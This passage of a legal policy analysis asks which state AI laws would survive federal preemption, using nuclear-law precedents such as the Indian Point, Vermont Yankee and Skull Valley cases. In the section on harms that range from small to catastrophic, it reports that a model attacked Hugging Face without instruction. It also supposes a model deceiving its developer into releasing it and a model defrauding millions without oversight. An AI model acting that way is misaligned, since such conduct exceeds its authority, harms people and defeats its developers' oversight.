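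Karas borrowed a two-part approach from a Minnesota trial judge. A state law is preempted if it regulates an activity listed in subsection (c) and the state's purpose was radiation safety. Any state law, whatever it regulates, is also preempted if it has a direct and substantial effect on radiation safety decisions.

Karas first considered whether the ban regulated an activity on the list. One item is disposal "into the ocean or sea," and he decided, after consulting a legal dictionary, that this did not include the Hudson. Another is disposal of nuclear material that the NRC considers too hazardous to dispose of without a license. New York argued that water with so little tritium was not a hazard. Karas replied that the item applies whenever disposal needs a license, even if a particular release would stay within the limits. The ban therefore regulated a listed activity, so he had to consider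 New York's purpose.

Karas called it "a close call" whether New York's economic reason was a pretext, and he decided the question in the state's favor. Holtec had a plausible case that it was a pretext, because the economic harm seemed to exist only because people were afraid of radiation. Harckham had told the Senate that news of the planned release "causes panic," and Levenberg had said that the public's perception of radiation would hurt tourism and property values. But the sponsors had also said repeatedly that they were trying to prevent economic damage, and Karas did not think that a link to public fear made this reason improper. He also declined to treat the February bill as evidence of what the legislature meant by a later one.

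New York still lost because of the law's effect on Holtec, which would have to give up a disposal method that federal rules allowed and choose another, such as evaporating the water, storing it in vented tanks, or mixing it with clay and taking it away by truck or train. New York objected that Holtec had not shown that any of these would be less safe. Karas answered that *English* concerns effects on decisions about safety levels, so Holtec did not need to prove an effect on safety itself. It was enough that the company had to investigate alternatives, choose one and make sure the new method complied with NRC rules.

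This reading makes "substantial" easy to satisfy. The amount of radiation at issue was tiny, and if having to plan a different disposal method is enough, almost any state law that rules out one way of handling radioactive material will be preempted. In Holtec's favor, the ban's effect was about as direct as possible, because it applied to the disposal decision itself and completely prohibited one of the choices.

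New York appealed to the Second Circuit in October 2025. Tracy Brown, president of the environmental group Riverkeeper, said Holtec could store the water on site but wanted to release it because that was cheaper, according to WAMC's *New York challenges federal ruling allowing wastewater dumping at Indian Point* (2025). In June 2026, Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict* reported that the court would soon hear oral arguments. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so Karas's decision stands for now.

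Holtec has done worse in Massachusetts, where it wants to release similar water from the closed Pilgrim plant into Cape Cod Bay. State officials refused permission in 2024 under a law that protects coastal waters from industrial waste in general. Barnes (2026) reports in *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* that the company lost an appeal in September. Massachusetts would have a better argument than New York under the purpose test, because its legislators did not write the law specifically for nuclear waste. But Cape Cod Bay is part of the sea, so the discharge is more plainly on the federal list. The effect on Holtec is nearly the same in both states, since it has to find another way to dispose of the water.

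### How the tests compare

Suppose that a judge had used only one of the tests in each of these disputes. The results would have been roughly as follows.

| State law | Purpose alone | Activity alone | Effect alone | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's reactor moratorium | Survives | Unclear | Probably survives | Survived |
| Minnesota's discharge limits | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |
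| English's claim for distress | Survives | Probably survives | Survives | Survived |
| Washington's Hanford law | Probably displaced | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |
| Virginia's mining ban | Displaced, if the motive was safety | Survives | Unclear | Survived |
| New York's discharge ban | Survives, narrowly | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced, now on appeal |

The purpose test performs worst here because it would have reversed the results in Virginia and New York. Legislators can also improve a law's chances of passing the test by drafting it carefully. New York's legislators knew about *Pacific Gas*, and Harckham told the Senate that federal law controlled the health effects and that he was relying on the exception for other purposes. He may well have been sincere, but a legislator who cared only about cancer could have made the same speech, and a judge would have had trouble telling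 the two apart.

Nuclear safety has economic consequences, so a state can nearly always find an economic reason for a safety rule. But if a few legislators talked about radiation, a court may mistakenly strike down a law that the state had every right to pass. In 2013 Judge Susan Carney reluctantly voted to strike down two Vermont laws on the Vermont Yankee reactor. She doubted that Congress had intended that result, which she attributed to *Pacific Gas* and its "expansive gloss" on the statute.

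An activity test avoids most of these problems because a judge can compare the state law with the federal statute. That worked well in Virginia, where the statute clearly put mining outside the NRC's authority. It worked less well in New York, where Karas had to decide whether a tidal river was a sea and what the NRC's licensing rules meant. Even when the list of activities is clear, people can disagree about which activity a state law regulates. California's moratorium looks like regulation of "construction," which is on the list, but it controlled only *whether* anyone could build a reactor, not *how* to build one.

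States can also get around a list of federally regulated activities by regulating an earlier step. Virginia could not set its own radiation standards for uranium mills, but under its ban on uranium mining, a mill that depended on local ore would have nothing to process. Roberts objected that the activity test allows this. A court applying the nuclear statute also could not use the activity test alone, because subsection (k) lets states regulate even the listed activities for reasons other than radiation. When a state law regulates a listed activity, the judge therefore still has to consider the law's purpose.

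The effect test makes it less useful for a state to disguise a safety law as something else. New York's economic findings persuaded Karas about the law's purpose, but he still struck it down. The drawback is that a state can pass a law for a proper reason, or one that never mentions nuclear power, and still lose part of it because of its effect on one company. The test also has no clear threshold. Wages, taxes and building codes all influence what a nuclear company spends on safety, and under *English* judges must decide which of these effects are "direct and substantial."

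### Predictability after four decades

Some results have been easy to predict since the Supreme Court decided *Pacific Gas* in 1983, or even earlier. A state that sets its own radiation limit for a reactor's water discharges will lose, as Minnesota did in 1971. At least since the Virginia case, a state has been likely to win if it regulates something the NRC has no power over. In cases that fall between these two, neither states nor companies can be confident of the result.

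The Supreme Court has described what states may not regulate, mostly without finding that a state law crossed the line. In 2025, Karas, a federal judge in New York, identified four of its decisions as relevant: *Pacific Gas*, *Silkwood*, *English* and *Virginia Uranium*. The state law survived in all four, so lower courts have had to work out what states may not do from general statements in those decisions. Karas had to look to a trial court in Minnesota for a way of combining those statements.

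The uncertainty also takes a long time to resolve. New York enacted its ban in August 2023, Holtec sued eight months later, and the trial court ruled 17 months after that. More than a year after the ruling, the appeal was still pending. The case took this long even though both sides agreed on most of the facts, including how much radiation the water would release, and the statute they were arguing about had been in force for more than sixty years.

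Congress could have removed some of the doubt by amending subsection (k), but it has left the wording as it was in 1959.

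## Which state AI laws would survive each test

No court has applied the purpose, activity or effect test to an AI law, so applying them takes assumptions. For the purpose and effect tests, suppose Congress gives the federal government sole authority over catastrophic risk from frontier models, in words copied from the nuclear statute. A state law then fails the purpose test if the state passed it to prevent a catastrophe. It fails the effect test if it directly and substantially changes a developer's decisions about catastrophic risk. The activity test needs a list of reserved activities. Section 121 of GAAIA has a detailed one in its definition of model development, although the sponsors have since dropped the clause.

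An asterisk below marks a result on which Trahan's office or Bullock has published an opinion. The other results are inferences from the state laws and the nuclear decisions.

| State law | Purpose test | Activity test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and AISMA | Displaced | Mostly displaced* | Probably displaced |
| California AB 2013 (training data summaries) | Survives | Probably displaced* | Survives |
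| Texas TRAIGA (ban on AI meant to encourage self-harm) | Survives | Disputed* | Survives |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Survives | Disputed* | Survives |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Survives | Disputed* | Probably survives |
| Bias audits for hiring software | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| Whistleblower law for frontier AI staff | Displaced | Probably survives | Probably survives |

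Only the three frontier safety laws would probably be preempted under every test. Most of the others would survive the purpose test, even where they affect how a company trains its models. The activity test produces most of the disputes.

### The frontier laws and their whistleblower sections

SB 53, RAISE and AISMA fail the purpose test because managing catastrophic risk is their stated aim. Trahan's office expected GAAIA to replace all three. But section 121 exempts state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents applies both to models in testing and to models in public use. New York could argue that the deadline is exempt for released models because it regulates activity after deployment.

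It could also argue that a company deploys a model by letting its own staff use it. Section 121's definition of "deploy" does not mention third parties, but the definition for GAAIA's own safety duties does. A judge who accepted both arguments would strike down the rules on safety frameworks and leave much of the incident reporting in place, which the sponsors evidently did not intend.

The whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws are harder to classify. They protect certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, so they fail the purpose test. In *English*, the Supreme Court allowed a nuclear whistleblower to sue for emotional distress under state law, but that law applied to everyone. A general whistleblower law would therefore pass the purpose test, while one written for frontier developers would fail it even if it gave employees the same protection.

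The activity test avoids this odd result because firing an employee is not a step in developing a model. The effect test probably avoids it too. A company that cannot punish critics may change its safety practices, but the Court in *English* thought that kind of influence was too indirect.

The result matters because GAAIA's own whistleblower section would protect only people who report violations of federal AI law. They could get reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them waive these rights by contract. Bullock objects that work on a frontier model could endanger the public without breaking any law. California protects some of the employees who would warn about such work. If a court displaced California's protection and left only GAAIA's, a safety researcher who warned her managers about a dangerous but lawful training run could lose her legal protection.

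### Bullock and Chilson on the word "model"

Most of the disputes in the activity column go back to a 2026 disagreement between Bullock and Neil Chilson, who wrote the reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, in his newsletter *Getting Out of Control*. Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and was formerly chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, according to his author page at Reason.

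Bullock predicts that judges would apply section 121 based on a state law's practical effect. If a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops models, a court would probably strike the law down, even if the text mentioned only deployment. He relies on cases such as *National Meat v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court treated a California ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses. He thinks GAAIA would almost certainly displace AB 2013, TRAIGA and SB 26-189, and might displace chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

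Chilson replies that section 121 protects only *model* development from state regulation, and that companies can comply with most state laws by changing the product built around the model. He concedes that the frontier laws, parts of AB 2013, and a California privacy rule on training decision-making software arguably regulate model development. But he doubts that a law on AI products "specifically" regulates models just because a company needs a better model to comply.

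The sponsors' wording gives Chilson some support. GAAIA's findings describe the clause as aimed at state rules "specifically targeting" model development, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office uses the same phrase. A law that targets chatbots and affects training only indirectly does not fit that description well. However, a judge would start with the operative clause, where the verb is "regulating" rather than "targeting."

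Colorado's law is a good test of the two positions. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a business to tell people when software will materially influence a decision about them in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

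Those duties fall on the business that uses the software. Bullock's "almost certainly" is hard to defend when applied to them, and Chilson is right that most of the law would survive.

A more vulnerable duty requires a company that sells the software to describe the categories of data used to train it, "to the extent known." This is a smaller version of the duty in AB 2013. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the lack of a size threshold as a reason for preempting that law, since startups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest laboratories.

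California could answer that AB 2013 only makes companies describe their data and does not tell them which data to use. Section 121's examples of development include choosing training objectives and fine-tuning, but not publishing a summary. This argument is reasonable but contradicts the sponsor's stated view. California would be better off under Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which covers disclosures about catastrophic risk and would probably not preempt AB 2013.

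Chilson's argument is weaker on how many companies develop models. Only a few companies train frontier models, but GAAIA defines a model as a set of trained weights, with no minimum size. A program that scores job applicants often contains such weights. The company that trained them is a model developer under section 121, and so is a company that fine-tuned someone else's model. Many of the sellers that Colorado regulates may therefore be model developers too.

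On the other hand, GAAIA uses a broader definition elsewhere. For a separate program on documenting models, section 123 defines a model as a software *component* that uses AI techniques. The drafters did not use that wording for preemption, which suggests that they meant to leave the filters and screens around a model to the states.

Trahan's office also expected GAAIA to preempt part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. A company can add some kinds of watermark after the model has produced an image, without changing the weights, so if Trahan's office was right, section 121 reaches further than Chilson thinks. But a court would give the sponsor's FAQ much less weight than the text of the law.

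TRAIGA, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, poses a different problem because it regulates development and deployment in the same sentence. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, nobody may "develop or deploy" an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. Bullock relies on similar bans elsewhere in TRAIGA, such as the ban on developing a system meant to produce child sexual abuse material. Chilson answers that Texas cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. This only partly answers Bullock, because Texas could still penalize a company for how it developed a system once the company deploys it.

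The dispute over the Texas law may make little practical difference. A company that does not intend to encourage suicide does not have to change its training. If a company did train a model to encourage suicide, section 121 might stop Texas from punishing the choice of training objective, but Texas could still punish the company for deploying the model.

A hiring-bias audit raises fewer problems because an auditor can measure bias from a tool's results. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor test an automated hiring tool no more than a year before using it, and to publish a summary of the audit. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's weights or training data to report that the tool recommends women at half the rate of men.

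ARI's objection that only retraining can correct a biased model may hold for a law that requires a developer to remove the bias. But an employer can comply with an audit law by measuring the bias and publishing the result, and can stop using the tool if the result is embarrassing. GAAIA would displace city laws along with state ones, but probably not this audit law.

### A chatbot that must not encourage self-harm

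Bullock and Chilson disagree most sharply about chatbots. Suppose Ohio requires anyone who runs a companion chatbot to prevent it from encouraging minors to harm themselves. The California company from the opening example trained the model behind its chatbot, so it has two ways to comply. It can add a filter, a second program that checks each reply and blocks dangerous ones, or retrain the model to stop writing them.

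| Test | If a filter is enough | If only retraining works |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Survives | Survives |
| Activity, judged by the law's text | Survives | Probably survives |
| Activity, judged by how companies can comply | Survives | Displaced |
| Effect on catastrophic-risk decisions | Survives | Uncertain |

Under the purpose test, the company's method makes no difference. Ohio wants to protect individual children who talk to a chatbot, not to prevent an incident that hurts more than 50 people. The law would survive even if Ohio ordered the company to retrain its model.

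A judge applying the activity test must first decide which activity Ohio is regulating. The text of Ohio's law covers running a chatbot, which happens after deployment. Section 121 exempts state laws on the use of products that contain a model, so a judge who considered nothing else would uphold Ohio's law even if the company had to retrain its model to comply.

Under Bullock's approach, the judge would also need engineering evidence on whether a filter works well enough. If one does, the law survives, even if this company prefers to retrain. If none does, the law in practice requires retraining, and section 121 displaces it. Bullock accepts that the exemption for deployed products would probably save some laws that affect development, and this case would test how many.

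A filter may satisfy a lenient state law but not a strict one. Suppose the chatbot writes 100,000 dangerous replies to minors in a year and the filter blocks 99 percent of them, so 1,000 get through. The company has probably complied if Ohio requires "reasonable measures." But if Ohio requires it to prevent every such reply, the company has broken the law 1,000 times and can argue that only retraining would help. Ohio could answer that retraining would not prevent every dangerous reply either, in which case no method would let the company comply.

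Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), which takes effect on July 1, 2027, mostly avoids this problem. Operators must have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis service. For minors, operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, role-playing a romance between an adult and a child, or making statements that "simulate emotional dependence." The attorney general can seek $1,000 for each violation, up to $500,000, or actual damages if greater.

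Chilson thinks operators can meet all these duties without changing the model. He is probably right about crisis referrals and reminding minors that they are talking to a machine. Emotional dependence might be harder to filter, because a single reply such as "I missed you" may look harmless and the problem may appear only over weeks of conversation. Still, the law requires only reasonable measures, so an operator that reviewed whole conversations could probably comply without retraining. DLA Piper also expects laws on companion chatbots to survive GAAIA. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious about chatbot laws that require changes to training.

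Idaho also exempts a model's developer from liability when another company runs the chatbot. An operator that licenses its model usually cannot retrain it, so Idaho may be able to expect only filters and other changes to the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model can also retrain the model, which under Bullock's approach gives it a better argument that the state is regulating its training. The statute could therefore survive a challenge from one operator but not from another.

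Filters cause a further difficulty that Bullock and Chilson don't discuss. A good filter is often a trained model with its own weights, and GAAIA's definition covers it. If operators could comply with Ohio's law only by training a filter, the company could argue that Ohio was regulating model development after all. A court would probably reject this argument if operators could buy a filter or rewrite the chatbot's instructions. But the argument does follow from section 121's wording, and Congress could prevent it by limiting the clause to frontier models.

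The effect test is about catastrophic risk, so a law requiring a self-harm filter would easily survive it. A law requiring retraining is less certain to survive. Teaching a model to respond better to a suicidal teenager should not change the information it has about viruses, but retraining for one purpose can weaken a model's other safeguards, so the company might have to repeat its tests for catastrophic risk. In the Indian Point case, Karas found a substantial effect because Holtec had to find another disposal method and check it against federal rules. Under his reading, having to repeat the tests might also be a substantial effect, though the Supreme Court's reasoning in *English* would probably require more.

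### Abilities that can cause both small and catastrophic harms

Ohio's chatbot law easily passes the purpose test because it addresses only one kind of harm. But some abilities can hurt one person or thousands. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help a thief empty a retiree's bank account or help an enemy shut down a power grid. A model that is good at deception could talk a customer into a bad loan or persuade its own developer that it is safe to release. A nuclear-style split would make states responsible for protecting the retiree and the customer and the federal government responsible for protecting the grid, even though the same model can create both kinds of risk.

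The state frontier laws use thresholds to separate catastrophes from other harms: 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Officials can apply these thresholds reasonably well after a disaster, when they can count the victims. But a safety rule has to apply before anyone is hurt, so officials need to predict how much damage an ability could do.

The Hugging Face hack shows how difficult it is to divide state from federal authority at $1 billion in damage. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that OpenAI's model attacked the company without instruction. An attack on one company may do far less damage than that, which would leave the harm to the states to regulate. But the same ability, used against a hospital network or a power grid, might exceed the threshold. California could correctly say that it was responding to the hack, and the developer could correctly say that the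 state was regulating catastrophic risk.

Small changes in the definition of catastrophic risk also move subjects from one government to the other. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that GAAIA's definition leaves out the state laws' requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Suppose a model acting without human oversight defrauds two million people of $600 each. The state laws would treat these as separate small thefts, but GAAIA's definition appears to let officials add them up to $1.2 billion and count the total as a catastrophe. If Congress used that definition for a nuclear-style split, the federal government might take over policing some consumer fraud, a job states have always done.

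Nuclear law avoids this problem because the NRC's authority over a reactor does not depend on how many people a leak might hurt. The nuclear statute does set a threshold for which materials a state may regulate, but the threshold is the amount of fissile material that could start a chain reaction, which an inspector can check in advance by weighing the material.

The closest equivalent for AI is computing power. Congress could put every risk from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under federal control, and developers would know before release whether a model crossed that line. The rule would be easy to apply, but companies build ordinary chatbots and office software on frontier models, so states would lose authority over many of the products that a nuclear-style split is supposed to leave to them.

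A state law about small harms could interfere with a federal decision about large ones, even if the threshold for catastrophe were clear. Suppose a federal agency lets a developer release a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because defenders need it to repair the power grid. Ohio then bans models that can help thieves break into bank accounts. The law passes the purpose test because it is meant as ordinary consumer protection and no single theft comes near $1 billion. But to comply, the developer may have to remove the ability that the agency wanted defenders to have. Only the effect test would clearly displace Ohio's law, though it might also displace state laws that have little effect on the model.

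### State tests for nuclear weapons knowledge

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 may already displace some state AI laws on nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the act makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. This "restricted data" includes a design that a student works out alone from public sources. Communicating it is a crime for anyone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe it will be used to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

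The government tested this power in 1979 against a magazine, *The Progressive*. A writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and gathered public information to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that combining the ideas was dangerous even though each was public, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the article. A language model might similarly assemble a weapon design from published physics, and Zhang and Henderson conclude that its answer could be restricted data. If a developer publishes the weights and anyone can extract the design from them, the weights might be restricted too.

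States might then have no authority over this risk, because the federal secrecy rules may already occupy the field. Zhang and Henderson's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped create, including nuclear ones.

The same reasoning could restrict tests that a state orders. To find out whether a model can design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to ask it and check the answer, and a correct answer might be restricted data. If the unredacted documents that a developer must give its Illinois auditor include the model's weapon design, the developer may be unable to obey both Illinois law and federal secrecy law, in which case federal law would prevail, at least for those documents. California's SB 53 is less likely to conflict with federal law because it requires developers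 to publish how they assess such dangers, with redactions for national security, but does not require them to show anyone the model's answers.

Zhang and Henderson's argument for field preemption is less well supported than the secrecy problem itself. They rely on the Atomic Energy Act having no savings clause. The Act does have one, subsection (k), but it limits only the section on reactors and nuclear materials and probably would not protect a state rule about secrets. *The Progressive* is also a weak precedent, because the judge's order was preliminary and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A state could also argue that it wants developers to keep the same secrets Congress does, but that would not save its law if federal rules occupy the field.

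The argument also covers only one of the dangers that the state frontier laws address. Congress has not made knowledge about pathogens or cyberattacks secret from the moment it is created, so the Atomic Energy Act would not stop Illinois from requiring tests for those dangers.

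## How states have regulated safety under other names

Exclusive federal authority over frontier AI safety would do little for AI companies if states could stop the same projects under other laws. States that opposed nuclear projects have tried to stop them using their ordinary powers over energy planning, roads, police services and company law. Courts struck down most of these attempts, but several of the projects failed anyway.

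### Vermont's search for "another word for safety"

The Vermont Yankee reactor opened in 1972 with a federal license that ran until March 21, 2012. Entergy, a Louisiana company, bought it in 2002. The owner also needed a certificate from a state utility board, and anyone who lost before the board could appeal to the Vermont Supreme Court.

Two laws gave Vermont's legislature control over the future of the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant. Act 74 (2005) required the legislature's approval to store any fuel the reactor used after March 2012. Act 160 (2006) required its approval to run the plant at all after that date. Legislators could close the plant by doing nothing, and no court could review their failure to act. They took up Act 160 a week after Entergy asked the NRC to license the plant for another 20 years. The NRC agreed in 2011, but the Vermont Senate had already voted down a bill to give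 the state's approval, so Entergy sued.

Vermont defended the laws as energy policy. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, struck them down in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), largely because of what legislators had said while writing them. Vermont does not normally transcribe its committee meetings, so the trial judge worked from many hours of recordings. When told that states may not regulate radiological safety, the chair of the Senate Finance Committee replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." In the House, one member reminded another that they could talk only about "economics and aesthetics." A third was pleased that the committee had "emasculated and sanitized" the bill's findings.

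Vermont had also put safety rules in contracts instead of statutes. In a 2005 agreement with the state, Entergy promised to space its waste casks in a certain way, monitor their radiation and do a more extensive flood study than the NRC required. It also promised not to argue that federal law overrode the utility board's authority. A state official had told legislators that anything touching on radiological safety would be better in such an agreement than in the bill. The judges treated the agreement as further evidence of motive but did not decide whether a company can validly give up a preemption argument.

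They then considered Vermont's three stated reasons:

- **Renewable power.** Vermont said that closing the reactor would make room for other sources. But the reactor supplied only a third of the state's electricity, and local utilities were already free to buy renewable power elsewhere. Vermont had also just let them buy from a nuclear plant in New Hampshire.
- **Lower costs.** In *Pacific Gas*, California's customers had to pay whatever their local monopoly's reactors cost. Vermont Yankee sold its power on a regional wholesale market, so utilities could switch suppliers if its prices rose. The state's own board had estimated in 2006 that the plant's cheap power would save customers about $61 million over the following years.
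- **Cleanup costs.** Vermont feared having to pay if Entergy went bankrupt. The judges answered that the NRC makes reactor owners set aside money for dismantling their plants.

The last answer is incomplete. The court itself noted that owners may not spend that money on storing used fuel, and the federal government had just abandoned its plan for a permanent repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, so a state could reasonably worry about who would pay to guard the fuel. The court accepted that other economic arguments might justify regulating such a plant, but the recordings made Vermont's arguments hard to believe.

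Entergy won on August 14, 2013, two years and four months after it sued. Less than two weeks later, it announced it would close Vermont Yankee anyway, because cheap natural gas had pushed down the price of electricity. Heflin records that the reactor shut down for good in December 2014. VermontBiz's *State loses appeal on right to close Vermont Yankee* reports that Vermont did not have to pay Entergy's legal bills, because the appeals court reversed a separate ruling that the state had violated the Commerce Clause.

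### Utah's "moat" around a waste site

Utah was much more open about its aims. In 1997 a group of electricity companies called Private Fuel Storage leased land from the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a tribe whose reservation lies about 50 miles from Salt Lake City. The companies wanted to store up to 40,000 tonnes of used reactor fuel there until the federal government opened a permanent repository.

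Between 1998 and 2001 Utah banned such storage and, in case the ban failed, passed a set of laws that would make it nearly impossible:

- An applicant for a state license had to pay a $5 million fee and post a bond of at least $2 billion.
- The operator had to pay the state at least 75 percent of the uninsured cost of a foreseeable accident.
- Shareholders lost their limited liability, so they could owe the company's debts personally.
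- Counties could not supply the site with police, firefighters, water, sewers or electricity.
- The state took over the only road to the reservation, and any disputed rail crossing needed the consent of the governor and the legislature.

The sponsor of the road laws called them a "moat." The tribe and the companies sued in 2001, and the Tenth Circuit ruled for them in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004).

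Utah argued that policing, fire protection and roads are traditional state business. The judges agreed but held that a state may not use those powers to regulate radiation hazards. Utah also argued that nobody had shown how much it would cost the companies to hire their own guards and firefighters. The judges thought an exact figure was unnecessary, because the ban on services was broad and applied only to nuclear waste sites. The NRC's licensing board had already found a $200 million insurance policy sufficient for accidents affecting people off the site, so Utah was replacing the federal judgment with its own by demanding more.

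Two lesser provisions survived, one requiring drug and alcohol tests for employees and the other authorizing lawsuits to settle water rights. The plaintiffs had challenged these only under the Commerce Clause and did not appeal when they lost.

The court distinguished Utah's laws from the ordinary injury and distress claims in *Silkwood* and *English*, which rested on general laws older than nuclear regulation. The Department of Justice made a similar distinction in its brief in *Nielson v. Private Fuel Storage*, where it urged the Supreme Court not to hear Utah's appeal. It added that, according to the trial court, the companies would probably not have built the site if the laws had stood. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in late 2005.

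Utah still kept the waste out, with help from the federal government. The NRC licensed the site in 2006, but that September the Interior Department rejected the lease and refused to let trains carrying the waste cross federal land. Its reasons for refusing the rail line included too few police at the site and possible harm to a new wilderness area nearby, according to the American Nuclear Society. Utah had passed a law to stop the county from sending police, though the courts had struck it down by then, and the state's representatives in Congress had promoted the wilderness area. A judge later overturned the Interior Department's decisions, but the department never issued new ones. The companies gave up in December 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Cancellation leaves no options for US waste*. One of them, Xcel Energy, had spent $23 million on the project by 2006 (MPR News' *Xcel spent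 $23 million on scuttled nuclear storage plan*).

Utah had cited a more successful example from Long Island, where Suffolk County refused in the 1980s to help plan for an emergency at the new Shoreham reactor. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 1985 because Congress had foreseen that local governments might not cooperate and had let utilities submit their own plans. The NRC's licensing board also accepted a New York law, passed long before for reasons unrelated to nuclear power, that kept private companies from doing police work in an emergency. Shoreham never operated commercially. Its opponents had withheld help that Congress did not require them to give, whereas Utah forbade its counties to provide services they might have been willing to sell.

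### California's ban on selling pork

A state can also ban the sale of a product without regulating how it is made. California tried this after a 2008 undercover video showed slaughterhouse workers kicking and dragging cows too sick to walk. It banned slaughterhouses from buying or butchering animals that could not walk and from selling their meat, and required that such animals be killed humanely at once.

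Federal law allowed slaughterhouses to keep a pig that could not walk, have an inspector examine it and perhaps sell its meat. It also barred states from adding to or changing the federal rules on slaughterhouse "premises, facilities and operations." California's supporters argued that the sales ban did neither, because a sale happens after the slaughterhouse has finished its work.

In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the ban's "inevitable effect" was to make slaughterhouses remove these pigs from production. If California could do that, any state could rewrite the federal rules by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked.

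Kagan distinguished California's law on pigs that cannot walk from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, without ruling on those bans. Where such a ban exists, nobody delivers horses to a slaughterhouse, so its workers never have to choose between state and federal instructions. But pigs often lose the ability to walk during transport or after they arrive, so California's law controlled how workers handled animals already at the slaughterhouse.

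This suggests that a state would have a better chance of banning a whole category of AI product than products made in a certain way. A state that prohibited companion chatbots for children would leave developers free to train their models as they liked. A ban on selling any model that had not passed the state's tests for biological weapons knowledge would look more like the pork law. But Kagan was applying an express clause that covered any "additional or different" state rule, and a court might be more lenient if Congress chose narrower words.

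### Storage bans in Texas and New Mexico

Texas and New Mexico have banned waste storage more directly. Interim Storage Partners planned a site in West Texas, and Holtec planned one in southeastern New Mexico. In September 2021, days before the NRC licensed the Texas site, Texas banned the storage of used fuel except at reactors. It also barred its environmental agency from issuing the water permits a storage site would need. New Mexico's 2023 law allows storage only if the state consents and a permanent repository is open somewhere.

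In the main court case, Texas challenged the federal license, and a federal appeals court canceled it in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2025, holding that Texas could not sue because it had never formally joined the NRC's licensing proceeding. No court appears to have ruled on whether federal law displaces either state ban.

New Mexico would probably lose a court challenge to its ban, because *Skull Valley* binds federal trial judges throughout the Tenth Circuit, which includes both Utah and New Mexico. But Holtec ended its agreement with the local landowners in 2025, saying it saw no workable way to proceed in the state. A storage company needs roads, permits and political goodwill for decades, so winning in court against a hostile state may not help it much.

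### What the states gained

| State or local action | Court ruling | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont's laws on its reactor | Struck down after 2 years and 4 months | Reactor kept running, then closed for market reasons |
| Utah's laws on used fuel | Nearly all struck down after about 3 years | Never built, after federal officials refused approvals |
| Suffolk County's refusal to plan | Upheld in 1985 | Reactor never operated commercially |
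| California's rules on pigs | Struck down after about 3 years | Slaughterhouses stayed under the federal rules |
| Texas's storage ban | No ruling on the ban | Licensed, but apparently not built |
| New Mexico's storage ban | No ruling on the ban | Holtec abandoned the site |

These states entered the field reserved for federal regulation, but they achieved less than the table suggests. Vermont Yankee closed because of gas prices, after Entergy had run it for nearly three years longer than Vermont's laws allowed. Utah's statutes alone did not stop the Skull Valley project. New Mexico has the best claim to have driven a company away with a law that no court had upheld.

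Delay would matter more to an AI company than to a reactor owner, because three years is a small part of a reactor's working life, but a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. A developer could ask a judge to suspend a state law while the case continued, and Entergy's victory at trial kept its plant open during the appeal. Without such an order, a state could regulate a generation of models before losing its case.

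### How states could do the same with AI

States already have similar powers over AI companies, and nearly all of them have legitimate uses.

**Data center permits.** On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry lost nearly all of them, and Capital B found only one win, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are not evidence that voters wanted to make AI models safer.

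Refusing a data center is also a poor way to protect residents from a dangerous model, because the developer can train the model elsewhere and still sell it to them. Utah, by contrast, could keep radioactive waste away from Salt Lake City by keeping it out of the state. The power to refuse a data center is more useful for bargaining. A state could offer a permit to a developer that agreed to outside safety audits, much as Vermont obtained its flood study.

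A state could charge data centers more for power, or make the largest ones get the legislature's approval before connecting to the grid. The charge might simply protect other customers from the cost of new power lines. The approval requirement would resemble Act 160, because legislators could block a project by doing nothing and would not have to give a reason.

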